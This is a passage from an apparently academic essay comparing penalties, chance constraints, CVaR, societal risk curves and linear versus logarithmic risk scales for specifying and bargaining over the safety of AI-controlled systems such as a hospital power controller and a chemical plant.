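The paper answers several objections. It accepts that penalties suit soft preferences and are convenient and often adequate, that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data. It replies that fixed penalties don't remove the last two difficulties. That seems right about new data, but the trouble with training is serious. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem with a network of only two parameters on which its own method and the leading alternatives fail to satisfy the constraint, and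 can remain arbitrarily far from doing so. Computation time is a weaker objection, because in that paper's fairness tests, with 90 to 9,900 constraints, each pass through the data took at most 1.3 times as long as in ordinary regularised training.

There is also a better case for penalties than the one that Ramirez and colleagues attack. Classical penalty methods charge only for the part of the risk above the limit, and the paper explicitly exempts them. In the S and T example, such a method would maximise

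benefit − w × max(0, risk − 0.0004)

over lotteries. Any w above 778 then makes the correct lottery, with a 1/3 chance of T, the only optimum. As *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) explains, a linear charge like this can be exact at a finite weight, whereas squaring the excess generally gives the exact solution only as the weight goes to infinity. Here the squared version would exceed the limit by about 389/w.

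*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses a squared penalty to train agents to explore as widely as possible within a safety limit. Late in training, the policies were within 0.01 of meeting the limit 92% of the time in a grid world and 94% in a pole-balancing task, compared with 51% and 53% for a method that adjusts a multiplier. Once the penalty weight was large enough, raising it further mainly slowed training. The penalty method also returns a single policy that is ready to deploy, which the multiplier method could not provide.

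This supports using penalties to find a policy, which a verifier can check regardless of the method that produced it. It doesn't support using penalties as utilities, because the penalty on excess risk is non-linear in the overall probability and so violates Independence, as the pass-or-fail threshold did. The parties could also leave the limit out of the utilities, as a later section discusses.

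### Why a multiplier is not an exchange rate

Suppose an engineer trains the hospital's policy under the limit of 0.0004 and uses the resulting multiplier, 778, as the weight w in the bargain. At this weight the hospital is indifferent between S and T, which are both worth 0.122 to it. Because the operator prefers T, the rule selects T, which violates the limit that produced the multiplier.

The number also changes with the limit, even if the hospital's attitude to outages stays the same:

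| Limit on risk | Best lottery | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | Fallback and S | 2,000 |
| Between 0.0001 and 0.001 | S and T | 778 |
| Above 0.001 | T for certain | 0 |

The multiplier changes with the list of policies too. If engineers invent a policy with a benefit of 0.6 at a risk of 0.0004, the multiplier rises from 778 to 1,333 at a limit of 0.0003 and falls to 500 at a limit of 0.0005. It also depends on whose benefit the training maximises. With the operator's gain as the objective, the multiplier between S and T is 333. In every case it measures how much of the objective is lost per unit of risk as the limit tightens slightly, which may have little to do with how bad an outage is for the hospital.

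Experiments show similar instability. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in several simulated environments, each of which needed its own range. In one environment, no value kept the reward high enough to meet the paper's criterion, so the researchers used the value that came closest, 0.3. When they used an adaptive multiplier instead, it peaked on average at 25% to 46% of its upper bound and then slowly declined. If a party took its "exchange rate" from such a run, its utility would depend on when training stopped.

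A multiplier does contain information about a party's values if the party knew all the options and chose its limit by weighing benefit against risk. A hospital that picked 0.0001 this way, and therefore chose S, would reveal a weight between 778 and 2,000. That range contains both Nash outcomes. If the hospital instead took 0.0001 from a regulation before anyone had trained S or T, the limit would reveal nothing about its weight.

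## Chance constraints, expected harm and conditional value at risk

Weighting the probability of a violation penalizes every violation equally. When harm varies in severity, a party can instead base its utility on the distribution of losses. It can limit the probability of a large loss, average all the losses, or average only the worst ones.

### Three ways to score one distribution

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that with the hospital's old controller a year has no outage with probability 0.90, and a single outage of 2, 6 or 20 hours with probabilities 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Let L be the number of hours lost in the year.

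- A *chance constraint* asks whether Pr(L > z) is at most some limit. With z at 4 hours and a limit of 5%, the controller passes, because the probability is 0.03 + 0.01 = 4%.
- *Expected harm* is the mean of L, which is 0.06 × 2 + 0.03 × 6 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.5 hours.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean loss in the worst fraction b of cases. With b at 5%, it is (0.01 × 20 + 0.03 × 6 + 0.01 × 2)/0.05 = 8 hours.

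The CVaR calculation uses only 0.01 of the 0.06 probability of a 2-hour outage, because the two longer outages make up 0.04 of the worst 0.05. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that discrete distributions require splitting an outcome's probability in this way. Averaging all losses of 2 hours or more would give 5 hours, and averaging only the losses above 2 hours would give 9.5 hours. Both of these averages jump as b changes.

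A chance constraint is the same thing as a limit on *value at risk* (VaR), the smallest loss that L exceeds with probability at most b. Here the VaR at 5% is 2 hours, which is below the hospital's limit of 4. The three scores can rank policies quite differently:

| Policy | Probability of losing more than 4 hours | Expected hours lost | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 4% | **0.5** | 8 |
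| The same, but the longest outage lasts 200 hours | 4% | 2.3 | 44 |
| A one-hour outage every year | 0% | 1 | **1** |

All three policies pass the chance constraint, so it gives the hospital no reason to prefer any of them. The old controller ranks best on expected harm, and the policy with a yearly one-hour outage ranks best on CVaR.

VaR ignores how bad the worst outages are, which Sarykalin and colleagues see as both a weakness and a strength. If the tail of the distribution comes from a poor model, VaR leaves out the unreliable values and its estimates are more stable. CVaR gives a better picture of the risk when the tail is modeled well, but can perform worse on new data when it isn't. Stanford University's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* call a confidence level of 0.999 meaningless unless one is sure about the tails.

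Of the three, only expected harm (with a minus sign) is an expected utility, so only it always satisfies Independence. It treats ten 2-hour outages as exactly as bad as one 20-hour outage. A hospital that disagrees can apply a nonlinear function to the length of each outage before averaging.

### Heating oil and the origin of chance constraints

Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds developed chance constraints in the 1950s while planning heating-oil production, and described the work in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958). Charnes and Cooper named the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959).

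Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* how chance constraints came about. Their client, Standard Oil of New Jersey, had to plan for demand that depended on the weather. They first modelled the problem as a game against nature, but a worst-case solution treats the weather as having "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some winters would make that impossible, and the company had already failed to do so several times. They therefore wrote the policy as a rule that should hold with a stated high probability.

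In those incidents, extraordinary measures from outside the company relieved the shortage. I suspect this is partly why the model has no term for how bad a failure is. A hospital whose generators have stopped may have no such outside help.

### When information has a negative value

In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), Roger Blau showed that someone who follows a chance constraint can be made worse off by learning more. Free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off, because the maximiser can always ignore it.

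*Uncertainty & Learning in Global Climate Analysis* (Lorenz, 2011) gives a simple example from joint work with Schmidt, Held and Kriegler. The climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is 2, 3 or 4 °C with equal probability, and a government wants at most a 50% chance of exceeding a fixed warming target. Policy I meets the target only if the sensitivity is 2 °C, policy II if it is 2 or 3 °C, and policy III in all cases. Suppose the policies cost 1, 2 and 6 respectively. These figures are invented, but any costs that rise steeply enough would work.

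| What the government learns before choosing | Choice | Average cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | II (risk 1/3) | 2 | – |
| Whether the sensitivity is 4 | III if it is, otherwise I (risk 1/2) | (6 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.67 | −0.67 |
| The exact sensitivity | I, II or III | (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3 | −1 |

Partial information has a negative value and perfect information an even lower one, so the government would pay to avoid learning either. Blau found the same pattern. If no policy could meet the target at a sensitivity of 4, the result would be worse, because the government would have no permissible choice after bad news.

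The trouble comes from reapplying the 50% limit after every message. After bad news, the government has to buy policy III, and the objective includes the extra cost but not the warming it prevents. One could instead apply the limit once, to the average risk over all possible messages. Charnes and colleagues already distinguished these two versions, as conditional and total probability constraints. With the total version, information never hurts, but the cheapest plan is to do nothing if the sensitivity turns out to be 4, since the other two cases keep the average risk down to 1/3. Lorenz and his co-authors find it hard to recommend giving up in the worst case merely because things would have gone well in the others.

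Blau's example began an argument that ran for more than a decade:

- Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, replied that Blau had hinted at the wider objections to their method without developing them.
- Hogan, Morris and Thompson, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), concluded that the method was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".
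- Charnes and Cooper (1983) answered that their critics' example was itself in error, and Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) called that answer tangential.
- Jagannathan proposed in 1985 to give the decision-maker a utility function that trades cost against the probability of failure, so that information never has a negative value. LaValle objected in a 1987 response that this solves a different problem and so doesn't refute Blau. Jagannathan's reply offered a counterexample to one of LaValle's claims.
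- Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, went over the exchange again and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model.

According to Lorenz and his co-authors, a rigorous analysis by LaValle in 1986 confirmed the problem, and the arithmetic above leaves little doubt about it. How much the problem matters is still an open question. Lorenz and his co-authors accept chance constraints where the parties will learn little, or where nobody needs to value information and plans are easy to change later.

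Neither condition is safe to assume for an AI system that is still being tested. Suppose the hospital's limit is 0.035 and it accepts policy R at a risk of 0.03. A free test could show whether R's true risk is 0 or 0.06, which are equally likely. The hospital would keep R if the risk were 0, but would have to find a more expensive policy or return to the fallback if it were 0.06, so it will vote against the test if it looks only at cost and the limit.

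### Trading cost against risk

Lorenz and his co-authors instead suggest cost-risk analysis, which minimises a weighted sum of cost and risk. If risk is measured as the probability of exceeding the limit, its weight in the sum is the penalty weight from the previous section, and information has value again.

Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, found another flaw in penalties that depend only on whether warming exceeds the limit. Such a penalty doesn't grow with the overshoot, so once compliance costs more than the whole penalty, the best policy is to make no effort. A hospital scored the same way would have no reason to shorten a 20-hour outage to 6 hours if it could not get below 4. The paper instead uses a penalty proportional to the overshoot, weighted so that, without learning, the best policy has a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C. In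 its model, learning the climate's sensitivity in 2015 instead of 2075 is then worth between 0.15% and 0.66% of consumption every year.

The two approaches can lead to the same advice. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) reports that they gave nearly equivalent results in an updated version of that climate model. Explicit estimates of damage to farming, work and health accounted for 58% of the risk implied by a 2 °C target with a 65% chance of success. The rest is precaution that the target includes beyond those estimates.

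### Calculating CVaR

Finding the worst 5% of cases first and averaging them afterwards is awkward when the policy itself is still changing. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that one minimisation does both:

CVaR = minimum over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/b }

For the old controller, c = 0 gives 0.5/0.05 = 10 hours and c = 4 gives 8.4. The minimum is at c = 2, where the formula gives 2 + (0.03 × 4 + 0.01 × 18)/0.05 = 8. The minimising c is the VaR, so the same calculation gives both VaR and CVaR. An optimiser can adjust the policy and c together, and if simulated cases replace the exact distribution, the problem often reduces to a linear program.

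Chance constraints are much harder to handle because the set of decisions that satisfy one may not be convex, and checking a small limit takes many simulations. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, calculate that a standard sampling method needs 285,063 samples to give a valid result with 99% confidence for a 1% limit and 200 decision variables. They look for a convex condition that is easier to check and guarantees the chance constraint is met.

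Let Z = L − 4, so that a positive Z breaks the hospital's limit. For any t > 0, the quantity max(1 + Z/t, 0) is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever Z is positive. Therefore

Pr(Z > 0) ≤ E[max(1 + Z/t, 0)]

If some t makes the right side at most b, the chance constraint holds. Multiplying by t and writing c for −t turns this condition into the formula above, which requires the CVaR of L to be at most 4 hours. Nemirovski and Shapiro prove that, among the convex functions that could replace the step function in this argument, the one used here gives the tightest bound.

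The substitute is cautious and can reject policies that meet the original requirement. The old controller passes the chance constraint, with 4% against a limit of 5%, but its CVaR is 8 hours. This caution may be tolerable in a test for an acceptable policy, but in a bargain it would remove options the party never objected to.

### CVaR for a requirement that holds or fails

If a requirement either holds or fails, set L = 1 for a violation and L = 0 otherwise. When p is at least b, the worst fraction b consists entirely of violations, so its mean is 1. When p is smaller, that fraction contains violations with probability p and successes with probability b − p, and its mean is p/b. Together,

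CVaR = the smaller of 1 and p/b

Every risk above b therefore counts as badly as certain failure. Let each party in the electricity example score a policy by 1 minus this number. The fallback's risk is 0.1, so with b at 0.1 or more, a party's gain is (0.1 − p)/b. This is the gain in satisfaction probability in another unit, and the bargain is unchanged. Below 0.1, the fallback scores 0 and the gains are no longer proportional to the reductions in risk:

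| b for both parties | Nash product for P | Nash product for R | Nash product for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81** | 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 | 0.5 × 0.9999 = 0.500 |
| 0.05 | **0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64** | 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.392 | 0 × 0.9998 = 0 |
| 0.02 | **0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25** | 0 × 0.95 = 0 | 0 × 0.9995 = 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.9 = 0 | 0 × 0.999 = 0 |

At b = 0.05, Q halves the hospital's risk, but the hospital gains no utility from it. At b = 0.01, the hospital gains no utility from any policy, not even P, which makes an outage ten times less likely. All the products are then zero and the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares are undefined. A party that wants to focus on extreme risks may therefore gain no utility from an agreement that would make it much safer.

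As long as both parties use the same b and it is above 0.01, both rules pick P. If the hospital keeps b at 0.1 and only the operator lowers its own, the result changes:

| Operator's b | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| 0.0415 to 0.1 | P |
| 0.0035 to 0.0415 | R |
| 0.00001 to 0.0035 | Q |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes the same two switches, at about 0.045 and 0.0022. A smaller b means more pessimism about probabilities, and here the more pessimistic party does better, in line with what Köbberling and Peters found. The operator could get its favourite policy by claiming to care only about the worst 0.3% of cases. If it claimed a b of 0.00001 or less, it would gain nothing from any policy and the talks would fail.

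Here too, a lottery's score can differ from the average score of its outcomes, as it can for any score that is not linear in p. At b = 0.05, the hospital scores P at 0.8 and the fallback at 0. An even draw between them has an overall risk of 0.055, so it scores 0, although the average of the two scores is 0.4.

### The worst margins

CVaR can also address the problem with averaging robustness scores, which are the margins by which trajectories meet a temporal-logic formula. In *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2021) treat the negative of the margin as a loss and apply a risk measure such as VaR or CVaR to it. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) justifies this approach on the grounds that the probability of satisfying a formula does not measure how robustly the system satisfies it.

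The risky policy from the section on margins scores +10 in 90% of runs and −1 in the rest, while the steady policy always scores +1.

| Score | Risky policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | **8.9** | 1 |
| Mean margin in the worst 20% of runs | **4.5** | 1 |
| Mean margin in the worst 10% of runs | −1 | **1** |

The steady policy ranks higher only if b is below about 12%. CVaR can therefore rank a policy that often fails the requirement above one that always meets it, unless b is close to the failure rate the party wants to exclude.

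Lindemann and colleagues define the exact risk using the distance between a trajectory and the nearest one that breaks the formula. This distance is hard to compute, so they approximate the risk using the ordinary robustness score. That score never exceeds the distance, so for any risk measure that rises when losses rise, the approximation never understates the risk. Overstating the risk is safe for a certificate, but it can distort a bargain because the overstatement may be large for one policy and zero for another. The approximate risk also has the units of the margin, which brings the usual difficulties with units.

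### Limits for accidents of every size

One chance constraint covers one severity. Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites sometimes use a whole family of them. They plot F(N), the expected number of accidents per year that kill N or more people, and require the curve to stay below a line

F(N) ≤ C/Nᵃ for every N

On logarithmic axes this line is straight, with a slope of −a. The slope expresses how averse the regulator is to large accidents. Here are two lines that agree about accidents with ten deaths:

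| Deaths | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in a million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in a million years | once in 100 million years |

A line with a slope of −1 allows accidents that kill between 100 and 1,000 people to cause as many expected deaths as those that kill between 10 and 100. Many people call this line neutral. A line with a slope of −2 allows the larger accidents to cause only a tenth as many expected deaths as the smaller ones. The Dutch guideline for chemical plants has a slope of −2 and allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years.

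One way to obtain a utility is to treat all points on the line as equally bad prospects. F(N) × Nᵃ is constant along the line, which suggests a loss of Nᵃ for an accident with N deaths. With a = 2, an accident that kills 100 people is 10,000 times as bad as one that kills a single person, so each death in the larger accident counts 100 times as much. A bargaining rule can use the expected value of this loss, whereas the line alone can only be used to pass or fail a policy.

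A slope of −1 is also weak against catastrophes, because the expected deaths it allows grow without limit as the largest possible accident gets larger. The expected number of deaths per year is the sum of F(N) over all N, which along the line is C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). This comes to about 7.5C if no accident can kill more than a thousand people and 14.4C if the maximum is a million. With a slope of −2, the total never exceeds 1.65C.

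### How AI risk thresholds are stated

Thresholds for advanced AI mostly avoid probabilities. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, distinguish four types:

- *Risk thresholds* limit the probability and severity of harm.
- *Capability thresholds* name abilities of a model together with the safeguards they call for.
- *Red lines* name abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
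- *Training compute thresholds* refer to the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

The survey collected the views of 166 experts in autumn 2024. They generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a limit, intentionally or not. They reached no consensus on how to justify any specific threshold.

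Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Under their template for such a limit, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. This is a chance constraint on the increase in risk, with X as the cut-off for severity. For now, they recommend that companies use such limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely on those thresholds for decisions. The specifications in Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA are closer to the template.

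A capability threshold is of very little use to a bargaining rule because it contains no violation probability. Where a numerical limit exists, its unit of exposure matters. Under American aviation guidance, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. For a controller that runs all year, the same hourly rate would give a failure probability of about nine in a million per year.

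Some industries have two risk limits. Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. One could score the first limit as 0 and the second as 1, but the limits don't determine the scores in between. A risk of one in 100,000 scores 0.91 if the score falls in proportion to the probability, and 0.5 if each tenfold reduction in risk raises the score by the same amount.

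## Linear and logarithmic scales for very small risks

A risk of one in 100,000 scored 0.91 on the linear scale and 0.5 on the logarithmic one, and the two scales differ more as risks get smaller. On a linear scale, cutting a risk from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ is worth a thousand times as much as cutting it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. On a logarithmic scale, the two cuts are worth the same, because each divides the risk by ten. The choice of scale already changed the outcome for P, Q and R. It is hardest to avoid when the harm is catastrophic, because the risks being compared are then usually tiny.

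### What each reduction achieves

The linear scale follows from expected utility if a party cares only whether its requirement holds. In practice, if a million hospitals used the same controller, the first cut would prevent about 900 outages a year and the second about one.

There is no such average for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that appeals to the long run can even count against expected utility. If a huge prize will almost certainly never arrive, ignoring it is almost certain to turn out best.

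The axioms support a better argument, because they apply to single decisions. Suppose a hospital's risk is 10⁻³, and a draw cuts it to 10⁻⁴ with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise changes nothing. The draw lowers the overall risk by 0.0000009, exactly as much as a certain cut from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. Both move the same probability from "broken" to "met", so by Independence the hospital should value them equally. The draw is worth a thousandth of a certain cut from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, so the cut from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ is too.

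Logarithmic scores fail this test, as the draw between P and Q showed. If the score is −log₁₀ p, a coin toss between policies with risks of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ has an average score of 5, the same as a policy with a risk of 10⁻⁵, but the coin toss is about fifty times as risky. The logarithm of the risk is therefore not an expected utility for a requirement that either holds or fails.

The error always favours gambles, including gambles on which world model is right. If two models were equally credible and a policy's risk was 10⁻³ in one and 10⁻⁷ in the other, a party that averaged the logarithmic scores would prefer that policy to one with a known risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵, even though the first policy's expected risk is 25 times higher.

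### Time until the first failure

A logarithmic scale can be an expected utility if the party cares about a different outcome. Suppose each year carries the same risk p of an irreversible catastrophe. The average wait for it is then 1/p years.

| What the party values | Cut from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | Cut from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Getting through the next year | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| Average number of years before the catastrophe | 9,000 | 9,000,000 |
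| Average logarithm of that number | 1 | 1 |

If the party's utility is the base-10 logarithm of the wait, its expected utility is very nearly −log₁₀ p minus a constant of about 0.25. Averaging two policies' scores is then correct, as long as the parties draw one policy at the start and keep it.

This defence works only if the party cares about what happens millions of years from now and expects the same annual risk throughout. If it looks only a century ahead, the chance of a catastrophe is roughly 100p for risks this small, so the scale is linear again.

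### Grades that rise by factors of ten

Engineers routinely grade reliability in powers of ten. The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, and each level allows a tenth of the failure probability of the one below. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets stricter limits for more severe failures. The European standard for structural design, EN 1990, uses a *reliability index* β, defined so that the failure probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −β. Its annual targets for β are 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2 for buildings whose collapse would have low, medium and high consequences. Each step of 0.5 makes failure 10 to 13 times less likely.

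| Scheme | First grade | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 to 4: failure when needed | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Minor to catastrophic aircraft failures, per flight-hour | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Low- to high-consequence buildings, per year | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | – |

These grades are weak evidence that each step is worth the same. In the aviation scheme, each class of failure must be a hundred times rarer than the class before. A regulator with a linear scale would set the same limits if it thought each class did a hundred times as much harm as the one before, as with societal risk curves.

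The one-in-a-billion limit also comes from adding risks. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target for all fatal system failures together is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the total equally gives 10⁻⁹ each. If one condition then rises to 10⁻⁷ and another falls to 10⁻¹¹, the average grade stays the same because the two changes, each of two powers of ten, cancel out. But the total risk nearly doubles, to 1.98 × 10⁻⁷.

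A logarithmic scale suits the accuracy of the risk estimates, but it does not necessarily reflect how much the risks matter. When the limit is 10⁻⁵, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to twice as high, and when it is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹, up to three times as high. The FAA also expects these calculations to supplement engineering judgement, and it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability.

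Using the grades directly as utilities would discard even more information. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), places anything that reduces risk by a factor of ten or less below the SIL scale. P, R and Q reduce the hospital's risk by factors of 10, 3.3 and 2. None would earn the hospital a grade, so all three Nash products would be zero.

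### What people pay for smaller risks

Surveys can show whether people value risk reductions linearly. Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, asked American parents whether they would buy a hypothetical vaccine that lowered their own or their child's risk of heart disease. Parents were willing to pay more per unit of risk reduction when the starting risk was lower. A starting risk 40% below the average raised this amount by at least 70%.

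On a logarithmic scale, the value of a unit of risk reduction is proportional to 1/p, so it would rise by 67% if the risk p fell by 40%. One of the equations that Gerking and colleagues fitted has this form. It gives a value of $120.80 for a cut of about 40%, whereas a constant value per unit gives $73.39. Some earlier studies also found a higher value per unit at lower starting risks, but others found the reverse or no effect.

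Willingness to pay depends on prices as well as harm, so even a consistent finding would not show which scale is right. In one of the paper's models, people spend money to reduce their own risk until a further unit of safety is worth what it costs. Someone whose risk is already low has probably used up the cheap precautions. If every halving of the risk p costs the same, this person will pay an amount per unit of risk reduction proportional to 1/p, even though their expected utility is linear in p. The parents' answers fit this model fairly well, since they would pay the same at the margin for equal proportional reductions for themselves and for their children.

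People also struggle with the size of small risks. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY* (willingness to pay for a year of life in full health) distinguishes two conditions. The weak condition is that people pay more for a larger improvement, and the strong condition is that they pay roughly in proportion to its size when the changes are small. In *Valuing a Reduction in the Risk of Chronic Kidney Disease*, a survey in several countries, more people accepted a given price when the reduction in risk was larger, which meets the weak condition. But the US Environmental Protection Agency, in a project description, lists insufficient sensitivity to size among the most significant ways such surveys violate theory, and notes that it affects valuations of health risks as well as environmental quality.

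This insensitivity counts against both scales, although it might seem to support the logarithmic one. From a starting risk of 10⁻³, a cut to 10⁻⁴ is worth 1.8 times as much as a cut to 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the linear scale and 3.3 times as much on the logarithmic scale, so neither scale describes people who would pay nearly the same for both cuts.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers go further than the linear scale and give the smallest probabilities no weight at all. The idea goes back to a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible n adds one dollar to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, but few people would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed neglecting the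 very improbable cases.

Monton defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He also has in mind "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a little money. A large enough promise outweighs any doubt about the stranger's honesty, so someone who maximises an unbounded expected utility has to pay.

A single pass-or-fail requirement doesn't create this problem, because its utility is bounded between "broken" and "met". The problem returns if a party attaches an enormous penalty weight to a violation and compares it with ordinary benefits. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every response to the problem has a serious drawback. Their argument also applies to harms. In one sequence of risks, the first is a certain death, and each later risk is 1% less likely but kills a thousand times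 as many people. If each risk is worse than the one before, then after 1,375 steps a risk of less than one in a million is worse than the certain death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either accept that at some step a 1% reduction in probability outweighs any increase in the number of deaths, or give up transitivity.

Discounting also needs a threshold. Kosonen reports three proposals:

- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day.
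- Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's risk of dying within a day.
- Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but considers the threshold subjective within reason.

Buffon's threshold equals the limit in Dalrymple's example specification, so anyone using the threshold would ignore every risk below that limit. Monton's threshold is so low that it would affect almost no engineering decisions.

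It is also unclear which probability to compare with the threshold. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. Each result is less likely than the threshold, so ignoring improbable results leaves nothing, although the game is clearly worth playing. Pruss offers this as a reason to refine discounting, not to abandon it. The same difficulty arises with safety risks. An outage under P has a probability of 1% a year, but if that risk is spread evenly over 8,760 hours, the probability for any particular hour is about one in a million. Kosonen suggests treating all outcomes with the same utility as one outcome, which would restore the 1%.

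Discounting also violates Independence, as a pass-or-fail limit on probability does. A party that ignores risks below 10⁻⁴ cares about a risk of 10⁻³, but not about a 5% chance of facing it, which is a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Kosonen shows that a trader can exploit such a party through a series of deals that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who excludes a possibility will refuse every bet on it. A hospital that ignored an outage risk would therefore pay nothing for insurance against it.

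The objection most relevant to bargaining is that ignored risks add up. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone fires into the air at a celebration. The bullet will probably hit somebody, but each person's risk is small enough to ignore, and everyone enjoys the noise. Every party then reports a gain, so a bargaining rule would permit the shooting. Similarly, if 100,000 hospitals each ignored an independent 10⁻⁵ annual risk of an outage, the chance of at least one outage in a year would be about 63%.

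A more modest reason to ignore tiny probabilities is that nobody knows them precisely. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues for rounding down because of this uncertainty. This reason depends on the quality of the evidence, so better evidence would lower the threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

### A bargain over one in a million

Suppose a city and a company bargain over an AI system that will run a chemical plant. The city requires only that there be no catastrophic release. The fallback is the existing system, which has a risk of 10⁻⁶ a year.

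| Policy | Risk of a release | City's gain (linear) | Company's gain | Product | Smaller share of largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 56% |
| Careful | 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 | **5.4 × 10⁻⁶** | **60%** |

Both rules select Careful. A difference in risk of 4 in 10 million outweighs 40% of the company's benefit, because moving from Fast to Careful multiplies the city's gain by 1.8 and divides the company's by only 1.67. On the logarithmic scale, the city gains 0.3 from Fast and 1 from Careful, so both rules select Careful by a wider margin.

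Neither scale accounts for how bad a release would be. The difference between the policies is 3,200 expected deaths a year if a release would kill eight billion people, and negligible if it would only break a window. But a billionfold difference in harm has no effect on either rule, for the same reason that the growing hospital got no safer policy. The city therefore has as much influence when its requirement is trivial as when it concerns human survival. Raising all three risks by a factor of 100,000, to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, doesn't change the outcome either.

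The size of the harm matters only relative to the city's other interests. Suppose the city would also collect £5 million in tax under Fast and £2 million under Careful. If a release does £1 trillion of damage, the reduction in risk is worth £0.5 million under Fast and £0.9 million under Careful, so the city prefers Fast, and both bargaining rules select it. The city prefers Careful once the damage exceeds £7.5 trillion, but both rules still select Fast until it exceeds £95 trillion. Beyond that, they select Careful however large the damage becomes. If a rule instead added the parties' gains in a common unit, the size of the damage would continue to affect the result, but someone would have to decide how many pounds of the company's profit equal one unit of the city's loss.

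Discounting changes the result in a less predictable way. Without the taxes, the outcome depends on the city's threshold:

| Probabilities that the city ignores | City's gain from Fast | City's gain from Careful | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | Careful |
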